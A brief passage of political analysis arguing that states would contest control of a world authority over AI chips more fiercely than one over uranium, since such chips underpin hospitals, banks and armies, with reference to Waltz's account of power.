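States are more likely to fight for control of a world authority over some technologies than over others. A uranium authority would mostly have affected mines, power stations and bomb factories. An authority over AI chips would have some say over the computers that hospitals, banks and armies use, and whoever controlled it would hold much of the power that Waltz expected states to fight over.
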